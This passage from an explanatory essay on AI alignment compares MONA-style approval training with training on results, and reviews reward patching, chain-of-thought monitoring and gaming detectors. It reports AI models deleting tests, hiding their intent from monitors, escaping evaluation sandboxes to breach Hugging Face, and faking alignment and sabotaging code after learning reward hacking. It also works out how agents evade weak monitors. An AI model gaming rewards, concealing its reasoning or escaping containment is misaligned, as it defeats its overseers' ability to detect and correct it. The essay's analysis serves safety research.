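Lindner confirmed to Filan that the MONA paper is mostly about outer misalignment, in which training rewards the bad behaviour. Byrnes thinks inner misalignment, in which an agent acquires aims that training never rewarded, would remain even if myopic training worked as its supporters intend.

As he argued about Karnofsky's audits, an agent that has to predict its auditors will form expectations about the future and probably come to care about some of them. Those expectations will often match the auditors' own, because what the auditors expect is somewhat connected to what would really happen. Caring about the future will therefore usually help the agent win approval.

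Byrnes accepts that myopic training would correct this if developers set it up properly. An agent that gave up some approval now to get something later would receive a lower reward, and training would weaken the habit. He worries about the much more common occasions when the two aims agree.

Suppose two agents order medicines for a hospital. One wants the pharmacist to think well of its next order, and the other wants the shelves to be full next month. Both propose sensible orders and get high ratings, so training does not favour one over the other. The second agent's interest in next month even helps it choose orders that the pharmacist likes, so each approval strengthens that interest. The agents would behave differently only in an unusual situation, perhaps when one of them could obtain permanent purchasing powers that nobody reviews. A sufficiently capable agent might obtain them at the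 first attempt, and a low rating afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

Byrnes also expects that when several aims explain past rewards equally well, the agent will tend to keep whichever it learned first. This prediction assumes that advanced AI will be brain-like, and he warns readers who expect a different kind of AI that his conclusions may not apply.

Farquhar and colleagues take seriously a similar possibility, which their blog post credits largely to discussions such as Ngo's. An agent might reason about its own goals and construction, then choose a single action that commits its later selves to a plan. Myopic training gives it no incentive to do this, but the kind of agent that does well in training for other reasons might also think it's a great idea. The researchers don't believe this has to happen, and they think developers have finer control over how an AI agent relates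 to its later selves than anyone has over how a human does.

Karnofsky suggested in reply that unintended aims which happen to match the reward in training might matter less under process-based supervision than under outcome-based supervision. Byrnes thought this was possible, but took it to mean only that outcome-based supervision is the worse of two bad options. That would still be a good reason to choose process-based supervision if outcome-based supervision is the only alternative, but Byrnes wants a strong reason to believe that an AI won't want to kill him.

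Byrnes's worry also depends on how much an agent thinks within a single step. He has in mind something like an hour of brainstorming with a large scratchpad and a stored copy of the internet. If each step allows only a little hidden thinking, he stops worrying about sudden betrayal but starts to doubt that the agent can do anything very useful. In MONA's programming experiment, the model wrote at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each of its two steps. It had very little room to develop the aims that Byrnes describes, so we can learn little from its good results about whether an agent that thinks for much longer would develop them.

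## The case for training on results

Many critics accept that an agent trained on approval has less reason to game later steps. They object that it will perform poorly because it can learn only what its overseers recognize as good. They base this objection on the history of AI and on arguments about how much an overseer can know.

### The record of hand-built systems

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation end up far ahead of methods that depend on human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through huge numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined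 search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more calculation. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes, while modern neural networks have far less human knowledge built in and perform much better.

Sutton explains this by the fact that computation keeps getting cheaper. Methods that build in human knowledge help at first, and researchers find them satisfying, but their progress levels off. Methods that can use the extra computation eventually overtake them.

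Stuhlmüller and Byun, who support process-based supervision, write in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) that vision and language processing began with structured systems and moved to end-to-end ones, which learn the whole path from input to answer at once. They admit that structured systems are much worse there, and that they don't know how to make such systems competitive on standard benchmarks.

They also think habit plays a part. When they wrote, DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on results than for collecting feedback on steps, and they thought researchers there tended to prefer results even where this worked worse. A reader of the MONA blog post later asked why companies hadn't already adopted the method if it could produce good agents. Shah, one of MONA's creators, declined to speculate about his employer but said that no AI company is so competent that he couldn't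 suggest improvements. The popularity of training on results is therefore weak evidence that it works better, and the benchmark scores are stronger evidence.

Sutton's contrast between human knowledge and computation isn't quite the contrast between judging steps and judging results. The 1997 chess program barely learned, so it isn't evidence that learning from results is better. His lesson applies most directly to decomposition, where people decide how to divide the work. Another reader of Ought's post had the same worry, that we often don't know the right process for a task and that prescribing one could limit a model's creativity.

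The lesson applies less to training on approval, because the agent still learns by a general method and can use as much computation as its developers can afford. Human knowledge enters only through the ratings. But careful human judgement doesn't get cheaper when chips do, so it could become the bottleneck unless models do much of the judging. The lesson's examples also come from tasks with a quick and reliable measure of success, such as whether a program won the game or recognized the word, so they don't show how to train an agent for tasks that lack one.

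### What Byrnes assumes

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes argues more directly that agents trained on approval will be weak. He compares a company whose chief executive insists on process-based supervision with one whose staff may do whatever produces the most powerful AI. The alignment tax is the difference in power between the two companies' systems. Byrnes expects it to be very large for AI capable of transforming the world, and perhaps unlimited, meaning that the safer system couldn't do anything significant.

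He limits this claim to the brain-like AI he expects, which he calls actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. One part of such a system chooses what to think or do, and another learns to predict how much reward will follow. The system also learns how its world works and uses this knowledge to plan.

He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that process-based supervision works as intended, so the agent cares only about how its next proposal will look in an audit.

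Byrnes concedes that process-based supervision might have left the systems of his day just as competent, or even made them more so, because they weren't very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. This exception will apply less as systems improve. He also worries that his objections have good answers that he didn't try hard enough to find.

### The auditor lacks the agent's context

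Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel (heats it after hardening to make it less brittle). After weeks on the design, the agent may have a good reason to ask. An auditor who looks only at this step can't tell whether it does without understanding the design so far and a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy.

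Because the agent has no goal of getting the aeroplane built, it will propose whatever looks best. Byrnes concludes that the audit must do more than confirm that the email is sensible. It must be able to pick out the one proposal that advances the project from a thousand or a million similar ones. In the extreme case, the auditor would have to redo much of the project herself. Otherwise, he expects the project to go worse than if she had done the work alone.

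If a good audit can rule out all but fifty of a thousand plausible emails, training can teach the agent to send one of the fifty, but not which one. That choice depends on whatever inclinations the agent already had, so Byrnes's assumption about future AI matters a great deal. A language model that has read a lot of engineers' writing will probably start out inclined to ask what an engineer would ask. An agent that acquired nearly all its abilities through reinforcement learning on approval might have no such inclination.

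Overseers can also reduce the fifty further by auditing only a few steps, as Karnofsky proposes, which leaves them hours for each. An AI assistant could read the project's whole record and tell the auditor which joint the question concerns. The agent could also explain its reasoning, and an auditor can often check a calculation she would never have thought to make. But explanations also give the agent a chance to win approval by persuasion.

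Training on results wouldn't easily teach the agent to send the right email either. One finished aeroplane provides one result, and training has to spread credit for it over thousands of steps. No manufacturer will build thousands of aeroplanes to find out which emails helped. Training on results can teach this kind of skill where many attempts are practical, perhaps in a simulation. Thorough audits with AI assistance therefore address much of the problem in the bolt example. They take a lot of work, and longer projects take more because the auditor has more context to recover.

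### The agent can't show what it doesn't know

In another of Byrnes's examples, an agent working on cheaper lidar proposes to buy an American laser safety standard for $225, claiming to be unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses. The auditor cannot check whether this is true. The agent may already know the answer and be pretending not to because careful-sounding proposals score well.

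The auditor can ask whether she would be unsure in the agent's place, but this is an unreliable guide to whether the agent is unsure. The agent may have learned the answer earlier in the project. The auditor may know something the agent doesn't, since she has a lifetime of experience and more time to think about this step. Either of them might also have had an insight that the other missed. Training on her ratings therefore teaches the agent to seek information that an outsider would expect it to need.

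The agent may buy documents it has no use for, and it may fail to ask for what it needs. If it is confused about something elementary, such as which units a supplier uses, it ought to ask, but the question would look foolish to an auditor who assumes that any competent engineer knows the answer.

Training on results is a good way to teach an agent when to look things up. Attempts in which the agent looked up what it didn't know will produce working designs more often than attempts in which it guessed, while looking up what it already knew only wastes money. Over many attempts, the agent learns to look things up when it doesn't know them, and nobody else has to find out what it knows.

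The auditor may understand the proposal fully and still be wrong about how unsure the agent was, so it doesn't help here that plans are easier to judge than to devise. AI assistants don't solve the problem either, because their uncertainty is also an imperfect stand-in for the agent's. Byrnes accepts that good enough interpretability tools would solve it by letting overseers check whether the agent was really unsure, but he assumes that we won't have them.

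The handicap is narrower than the example suggests, though. In Karnofsky's arrangement, the agent can consult a stored copy of the internet while it prepares a proposal. If it looks something up because it is confused, the proposal improves, and training reinforces everything the agent did to prepare it. Byrnes himself expects such training to reward an agent for knowing what confuses it. The problem arises when the agent needs information from outside its closed workspace and has to buy it, ask someone for it or run an experiment.

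Developers could also lengthen the optimization horizon. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that credits an action with the rewards of the next few steps and uses approval only for later effects. If the agent buys the standard now and this leads to a better design and a higher reward two steps later, the purchase gets credit for its actual usefulness. But the agent can then also be rewarded for gaming that fits within the longer horizon. Developers would need a horizon so long to credit information that proves useful only weeks later that they would lose most of MONA's protection. This objection from Byrnes is probably the hardest to answer without reading the agent's internal workings.

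### Good moves that nobody would approve

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder, but turned out to be brilliant. Byrnes cites expert commentators who said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing like AlphaGo. An overseer who rates each move in advance won't reward a move like move 37. Byrnes infers that process-based supervision prevents an agent from acting on any understanding of the world that its supervisor lacks. He thinks thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce this limitation but not eliminate it. Farquhar and colleagues agree that getting move 37 from MONA would be difficult, if not impossible.

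Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, make a general version of the argument in an essay on what they call the era of experience. They write that when an expert judges an agent's actions in advance, the agent usually hits an "impenetrable ceiling", because it can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They want agents to learn from rewards from the environment. Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reproduces the passage.

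An agent trained on an overseer's approval isn't necessarily limited to the overseer's own ability, because judging a plan is often easier than devising one. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where the approval for an action equals the reward expected if the agent takes that action and an expert then takes over. An agent trained by MONA on this approval does at least as well as the expert in every situation.

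The invented chances of winning in the table below show why. The expert would normally play move A.

| Next move | The expert plays the rest of the game | A much stronger player plays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 80% |

An agent that imitates the expert plays A and wins half its games. The expert would never have thought of B, but once it is played, they can see that they would do better from the resulting position. They therefore give B the highest approval, and the MONA agent learns to play it. The agent makes the same kind of improvement at every later move, so it wins at least 60% of the time.

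But the agent won't learn C, the best move, because the expert wouldn't find the follow-up it needs and so gives it a low rating. An agent trained on wins can learn the move and the follow-up together. Developers could raise the limit on the agent's skill by putting the improved agent in the expert's place and training again, as some standard reinforcement learning methods do. Approval would then depend on how well the agent plays rather than on what a person understands, which defeats much of the purpose of process-based supervision.

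The proof also assumes that the expert's forecasts are accurate and that training always finds the action with the highest approval. Real overseers don't know their own chances that precisely. The guarantee also concerns the original reward, including its flaws.

How much an overseer can't judge depends on the task. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, told Lindner that move 37 may be a poor example of a move that people couldn't judge. Lee Sedol thought hard about it instead of dismissing it, and commentators found it unusual but seemed to half understand it. Filan guessed that a strong amateur would have rated it low, while a top professional of the time might have rated it high. Some opening moves by AlphaGo's successors are better examples, because people saw their merit only after following the play further. Even then, looking about ten moves ahead in a game of around 200 was often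 enough.

Lindner thinks a team of experts debating each move might well have approved move 37. He accepts that some exceptional moves would remain out of reach, but expects agents trained on approval to become significantly better than people at many tasks. He often recognizes that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself, so he expects that an agent trained on such judgements could do better research than he does. He doesn't claim that it would match the best agent that training on results could produce.

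Filan suggested an experiment to find out how much competence an agent can gain from approval alone. A developer would train a program like AlphaGo using only a strong amateur's estimate of each position as approval, then measure how far the program surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the proposal. Go would suit the test unusually well because everyone agrees on who won.

For the same reason, Go makes training on results look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues point out that move 37 was good because the rules of Go specify the reward perfectly. Elsewhere, an incomprehensible strategy that scores well may be a discovery, or it may exploit a flaw in the measure. If a trading agent makes unusual profits in a way that nobody understands, it may have found a real pattern in the market or a way to manipulate prices. Training on profit rewards the agent in either case. An overseer who withholds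 approval until someone can explain the trades would prevent the manipulation but also lose the discovery. Byrnes's objection therefore stands, but how much it matters depends on how far people can trust the measure. In their 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, since they thought people could probably still detect and correct gaming before it did catastrophic harm.

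### Tasks with no results to learn from

Byrnes compares the safer agent with a more capable one trained on results, but there may be no such agent for tasks with no results to train on, such as Ought's thirty-year forecasts. Ought thinks an agent trained on good judgement may be the best available for these tasks.

Ought's point is weaker if ability carries over from one task to another. An agent that became very good at programming and mathematics by training on results might also make better long-term forecasts than one whose overseers approved every step of its forecasting. The point still rebuts the claim that training on results is always the stronger method, but not the claim that it produces stronger agents overall.

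Many useful tasks fall in between, with results that arrive late and are hard to interpret. Ought's example is an AI that advises on business decisions. A developer could train it on the long-term returns from past trades, product launches and hiring, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools for evaluating them. A compromise is to use the supervisor's judgement to narrow the options, then use a model that predicts long-term returns to choose among those that look about equally good.

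The same compromise might help the agent that is designing an aeroplane. If an auditor can narrow a thousand emails to fifty but no further, a predictor trained on past projects could choose among the fifty. The predictor could do only limited damage, because the auditor has already judged all fifty acceptable. But if the measure of success were flawed, the predictor would choose whichever email best exploited the flaw, which would bring back some of the risk that supervision was meant to remove.

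### Predicting a system from its goal

The reader who doubted that Ought's systems would be easier to predict than ones trained on results was arguing about safety, not competence. If a system is trained for a known result, we know what it will try to bring about, even if its methods are obscure. For example, almost anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat them, even though they can't predict its next move.

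However, the prediction is only as good as the description of the result. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to write programs that passed its own tests. Anyone could have correctly predicted that the programs would pass, but many of them were still bad. Another commenter on Ought's post raised a related problem. A system trained only on a measured result, without insight into how the system reaches it, may misbehave when conditions differ from those in training. Its maintainers would have reason to worry about this even if they gave no thought to catastrophes.

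The reader's advice to focus on specifying the result therefore suits tasks such as programming with a thorough set of hidden tests. The objection also applies much more to Ought's decomposition than to MONA. An agent trained by MONA can be a single network, without many hand-designed parts that could interact in unexpected ways. Its goal is also known: to propose what its overseer will approve.

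The same reader thought that modular systems might compete on cost. For a developer building a robotic arm, connecting a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose action network would probably be much cheaper than training one network to turn camera images directly into movements, because many products could share the expense of training the general-purpose networks. This advantage lasts only while training costs more than running the system. It also wouldn't settle the dispute over supervision, since developers could train both networks on results.

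## Training on results while watching for gaming

A developer who accepts that training on results produces stronger agents can keep that training, watch what the agent does, and change the reward whenever someone finds the agent gaming it. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching. Although they invented MONA, they recommended patching, together with closer monitoring, for the systems of 2025.

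### Patching the reward

Suppose an agent that repairs faulty programs starts deleting the tests its programs fail, and someone notices this in its logs. The developer can make the test files read-only or, if the agent sometimes has a good reason to edit tests, have the grader take points off for deletions. The developer can also retrain a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a piece of work, on examples of these deletions. Training then resumes, and deleting tests no longer raises the agent's reward.

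Developers often also limit how far training can move the agent from the model they started with. They lower its reward when its choices become very unlike the original model's, or they stop training early. The original model learned mostly by imitating human text, so an agent that stays close to it is less likely to develop strange tricks. But distance from the original model doesn't measure danger, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. An agent could move a long way by learning an unusual but honest method of finding faults, and only a little by learning to delete a test. The right limit is also hard to choose when nobody can see the gaming it should prevent.

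Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA's cost in ability wasn't yet worth paying, because agents were still weak and did fairly low-stakes work. They also set out what patching assumes:

1. The overseer can tell that the agent did something bad.
2. The developer can design a fix that removes the behaviour without spoiling the agent.
3. The developer can switch the agent off and replace it with the corrected version.
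4. All of this happens before the behaviour does serious damage.

Farquhar and colleagues thought these assumptions were reasonable for the systems of 2025, though they noted that good fixes are often hard to design. They expect detection to fail once agents' behavior has bad results but people can't tell what went wrong, or whether anything did. Replacing an agent becomes difficult when it handles complex work in real time or has a reason to resist being switched off. If models look capable of copying themselves to other computers, Farquhar and colleagues would presume that people will miss some important kinds of gaming or be unable to patch them. They think MONA may be necessary at that point, though not sufficient.

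They make an exception when a developer can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures in some safety property and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. In that case, they think MONA may be needed already, for weaker systems too.

### What a developer does in practice

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a September 2026 post, gives initial guidelines for this kind of training. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks, of the kind engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration, since new abilities make AI models hard to analyse so rigorously.

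According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's first line of defence is to avoid rewarding gaming during training. The company advises developers to use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the training data, and to tune graders to penalize models that exploit their environments. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, adds that the agents should find and repair faulty training environments, where a model could score highly without doing the task.

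Where possible, repairing the environment is probably a better fix than penalizing the agent for gaming it. If deleting a test earns no reward, the agent gains nothing by hiding the deletion. With only a penalty, an agent that can avoid detection still gains from deleting the test.

The guidelines also cover cases where a patch comes too late. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants training to pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Another staff member writes a dissenting report on each safety case, looking for flaws, and the training team has to reply. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers should rerun training under changed conditions, for example without one ingredient, to look for the cause.

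Besides correcting a number, this position therefore requires an organization that reads its alerts and is willing to stop. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's safety standards.

### When the monitor's verdict becomes the reward

A developer can use a monitor to alert people to possible cheating, or make it part of the agent's reward by penalizing whatever the monitor flags. If the monitor affects the reward, the agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating in a way that the monitor misses.

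Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt scores 0.6 on average, a successful cheat scores 1, and the developer takes off 1 point for every cheat the monitor catches. Cheating then scores higher on average only if the monitor catches fewer than 40% of cheats. A monitor that catches 90% overall can still fail, because the agent tries many variations. If the monitor catches one of them only 10% of the time, that variation scores 0.9 on average and training strengthens it. The monitor therefore has to do well on the variation it handles worst, among those the agent tries. A penalty of 5 points would reduce the required catch rate to about 8%, but it would also apply to honest attempts flagged by mistake. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, honest work loses 0.1 on average.

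Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. They add that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers, generally needs less data than evolution. In their loan experiment, a model under ordinary training learned to get forbidden information past a weak monitor. They conclude that developers who train on a monitor's verdicts shouldn't also credit each step with rewards from the whole task, unless they can accept concealed reasoning.

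This objection applies more to some monitors than to others. When a script compares the test files before and after a task and penalizes deletions, the agent has little room to disguise what it did. It has much more room when a language model judges whether its code looks honest.

### Why graders don't see the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer or act, and developers have trained them largely on final answers. The chain of thought can reveal cheating that the finished work conceals, because a model planning to cheat sometimes writes down the plan. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

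Several developers try not to let the grader read the agent's reasoning as well as its results and mark down attempts that contain a plan to cheat. OpenAI's guidelines say that automated graders shouldn't see the reasoning at all. This is because penalizing a thought has a different effect from penalizing an action.

A grader that penalizes deleting a test can stop that harmful behaviour, though the model may find another trick. If the grader instead penalizes the thought "I'll delete the test", the model can stop writing it and still delete the test. The developer then loses a harmless sentence that revealed the plan. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalizing such thoughts leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and teaches models to hide their intent.

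This policy keeps useful information out of training. A grader that read the reasoning could recognise gaming that is invisible in the code, and training could penalise it at once. Under the policy, only monitors and the people they alert use the reasoning, and those people then repair an environment or stop a run. Some pressure on the reasoning probably remains, because developers who keep discarding models with worrying thoughts will tend to end up with models whose thoughts look clean. But developers make such choices only a few times, while graders score enormous numbers of attempts.

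Developers have also failed to keep to the policy. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders accidentally had access to the written reasoning during part of the training of several recent OpenAI models. The same thing happened at Anthropic in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

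Redwood, a research organisation that works on controlling potentially untrustworthy AI systems, judged that OpenAI's follow-up tests removed about 80% of the additional concern. It estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had taught the affected models not to mention things like a wish for power. The tests couldn't rule this out because training runs are so large that an effect on the grader too small to measure could still remove a rare kind of remark over a whole run. In that case, monitors would probably still catch a model taking a damaging action, but developers would have lost early evidence about its aims.

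Redwood also thinks it's a mistake to focus too much on this one error. Models sometimes learn from the outputs of earlier models, whose reasoning may already be unreliable. Rewarding clean-looking answers can also affect the reasoning that comes before them. So hiding the reasoning from the grader is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, which suggests that concealment may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model that has to work out a complicated plan in writing can't easily leave the plan out. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways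 of checking models that don't rely on their written reasoning.

### How well detectors find attempts

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how to decide what counts as an example of gaming when training a detector, a problem that arises before any agent tries to evade a monitor. An agent that deletes a failing test may then pass, or it may still fail because another test catches its faulty code. The agent's intention is the same in both cases, but the score is distorted only if the cheat succeeds.

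Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, made 173,561 attempts at programming problems. It had up to three turns per problem, and in one version of the task it could edit the visible tests as well as its own program. Twelve hidden tests for each problem showed whether the program worked. Another language model, GPT-5.4, read most of the attempts and marked those in which the agent had tampered with tests, written the expected outputs into its program or otherwise tried a shortcut. People checked a sample of 305 attempts, with some help from a language model, and agreed with the final labels on 97% of them.

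The researchers then trained detectors on two definitions of gaming. One counted every attempted shortcut, and the other counted only shortcuts that passed the visible tests while the program failed the hidden ones. They scored each detector by how often it rated a cheating attempt more suspicious than an honest attempt at the same problem. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

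| Trained on | Tested on | Score, where tests were editable |
|---|---|---|
| Successful cheats | Successful cheats | 0.882–0.987 |
| Successful cheats | All attempts | 0.133–0.650 |
| All attempts | All attempts | 0.962–0.998 |

A score of 0.133 means the detector usually rated the cheats less suspicious than the honest work. These detectors probably learned to recognize signs of success, which a failed cheat lacks. The gap was smaller when the agent couldn't edit the tests.

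Developers are more likely to notice cheats that worked. A detector trained on the cheats they notice will overlook an agent that keeps trying to cheat and failing, although those failures are the earliest warning that training has given it the habit of cheating.

Jiang and colleagues' own detector reads the model's internal activity as it writes, so it can flag possible cheating before the agent has finished. When they added some simple features of the finished files, it scored 0.997 and took 8 milliseconds. They then used the detector to penalize suspected cheating in reinforcement learning. With strong penalties, the share of cheats among passing solutions fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed.

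That is good evidence against the view that training on a detector always teaches evasion. But the model was small, wrote at most 600 tokens per turn and had a few familiar tricks available. The labels came from a judge reading the finished files, so the researchers would have counted the model as honest if it had learned a trick the judge didn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues worry about much more capable agents with many more ways to cheat.

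A detector that scores well in such a test can also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is a cheat, and a detector catches 95% of cheats but wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. In a million attempts, it flags 950 cheats and 9,990 honest attempts, so about eleven of every twelve alarms are false.

OpenAI deals with this by checking in stages. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, simple detectors read the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents can read the whole transcript before deciding whether to call a person. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this takes roughly 20% of the compute used for the inference (running a model rather than training it) being monitored.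 Developers who use MONA give up some of the agent's ability, while those who monitor and patch need computing power and people's time, and need more as the agents do more work.

### Gaming by frontier agents in 2025 and 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating, and it didn't regard them as robust. METR had to find cheats to calculate this range, so people can catch a good deal of gaming. But gaming had become common enough to make a standard measure of ability nearly unusable, and the low figure is correct only if METR found every cheat.

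In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by wanting to understand how the evaluation scored them, not by stealing the answers. Training on results could be expected to produce this motive, because an agent that knows how its work is scored can raise its score more easily. But METR's finding doesn't establish that training caused the motive.

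The incident is evidence against the assumption that people can act in time. The break-in happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had until then focused especially on frontier training runs and internal use, which it considered the highest risks.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

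Those times are encouraging, though they come from the company itself. The September case is better evidence than the replay because it happened live. In the replay, OpenAI knew what it was looking for, and the recorded agents couldn't respond to the monitors. A quick alert gives people time to stop the run and investigate why the agent acted as it did, but it doesn't correct the reward.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which patching went roughly as its supporters intend. While using a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, added monitoring of whole stretches of work, and then restored limited access. It could do this because the model had only a few users and was easy to withdraw.

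Correction may also miss the consequences of gaming. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to game programming tasks in training also began to misbehave elsewhere. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the gaming. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable there stopped the wider misbehaviour, though the model still gamed its tasks.

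The experiment was set up to make gaming likely, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does make detecting small cheats more urgent. If there were no other harm, a developer might reasonably ignore a model occasionally writing the expected output into a program.

### Gaming that nobody notices

OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may misbehave half as often, or the monitors may miss more of its misbehaviour, since OpenAI also says that Astra is harder to monitor. In a hypothetical case where both models misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often.

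The improvement is probably at least partly real. OpenAI saw Astra evade monitors mostly when instructed to, and in separate tests Astra was better than Sol at staying within its permissions. Models can notice that they are being tested, though. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often think about what a test is measuring. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would fear. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

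One way to find gaming without relying on a monitor is to compare the measured result with something the agent couldn't influence. Hidden tests do this for programs. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark described by Jiang and colleagues, uses tests that contradict the written task, so a model that passes them must have departed from its instructions. Such comparisons would be most useful if developers ran them on the same model at several points in reinforcement learning, to show whether training made gaming more common. OpenAI tracks misbehaviour flags across training, but a falling count could mean either that the model is gaming less or that more of its gaming goes unflagged. Tasks such as Ought's long-range forecasts have no equivalent of a hidden test.

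Repeated patching can make this worse. Each patch removes a trick that people noticed, so the remaining tricks are increasingly ones they don't notice. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomed OpenAI's decision to withdraw its long-task model, but argued that developers who patch one marginal problem after another are "sitting on a time bomb". Farquhar and colleagues expect something similar in the longer term. They differ from thezvi mainly because, in 2025, they thought there was still time to rely on patching.

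Outside assessors may reduce the uncertainty a little. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations access to some internal resources, including models partway through training, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six for four months to assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will publish its findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions.

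## Does grading steps stop gaming or move it to the grader?

A developer who fixes a reward to stop gaming has to notice the gaming first. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to work even when nobody notices it, and tested it against ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. They report giving both methods identical supervision and changing only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps, so a better grader couldn't explain any advantage MONA showed.

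### Tests the model writes for itself

In the programming experiment with the easy tests, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models, on 649 short Python problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. Every problem also came with ten to twenty reliable tests, so the researchers could check whether the model's programs really worked.

The model had to write ten tests per problem. A separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, unchanged by the training, worked out what each test's output should be. A test earned 1 point if its input was allowed and its expected output was right, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and nothing otherwise. The reward for this step was essentially the average of these scores. The reward for writing the program was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code.

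Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds, which change the order of the problems and the model's random choices. Models under ordinary training earned more reward than models under MONA but did worse on the reliable tests. The researchers plotted these results as curves, without giving exact figures. They also confirmed that models under both methods tried writing easy tests at some point, so MONA didn't succeed just because its models never found that trick.

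The penalty for long code probably mattered more than it seems. Typical programs lost between 0.2 and 1.0 points to it, while passing every test earned only 1. A program that always returns the same value is very short, so tests that such a program could pass led to high rewards under ordinary training. The penalty may also have discouraged the MONA models from the single-step trick of hard-coding the expected outputs in if-else branches. Ten branches of forty characters each would lose 0.8 points. If so, MONA models trained without the penalty might use that trick more.

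The starting prompt is a bigger limitation. Gemini had already trained so much on similar problems that it had little room to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" whose task was to write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected how the model explored and learned in subtle ways. It may have made poor tests more common from the start, making the trick easier to find. Some of MONA's improvement on the reliable tests may also just come from a capable model learning to ignore a strange instruction. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, since both started from the same prompt, but it is weak evidence about whether MONA can teach a model something new.

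### Loan decisions that should ignore nationality

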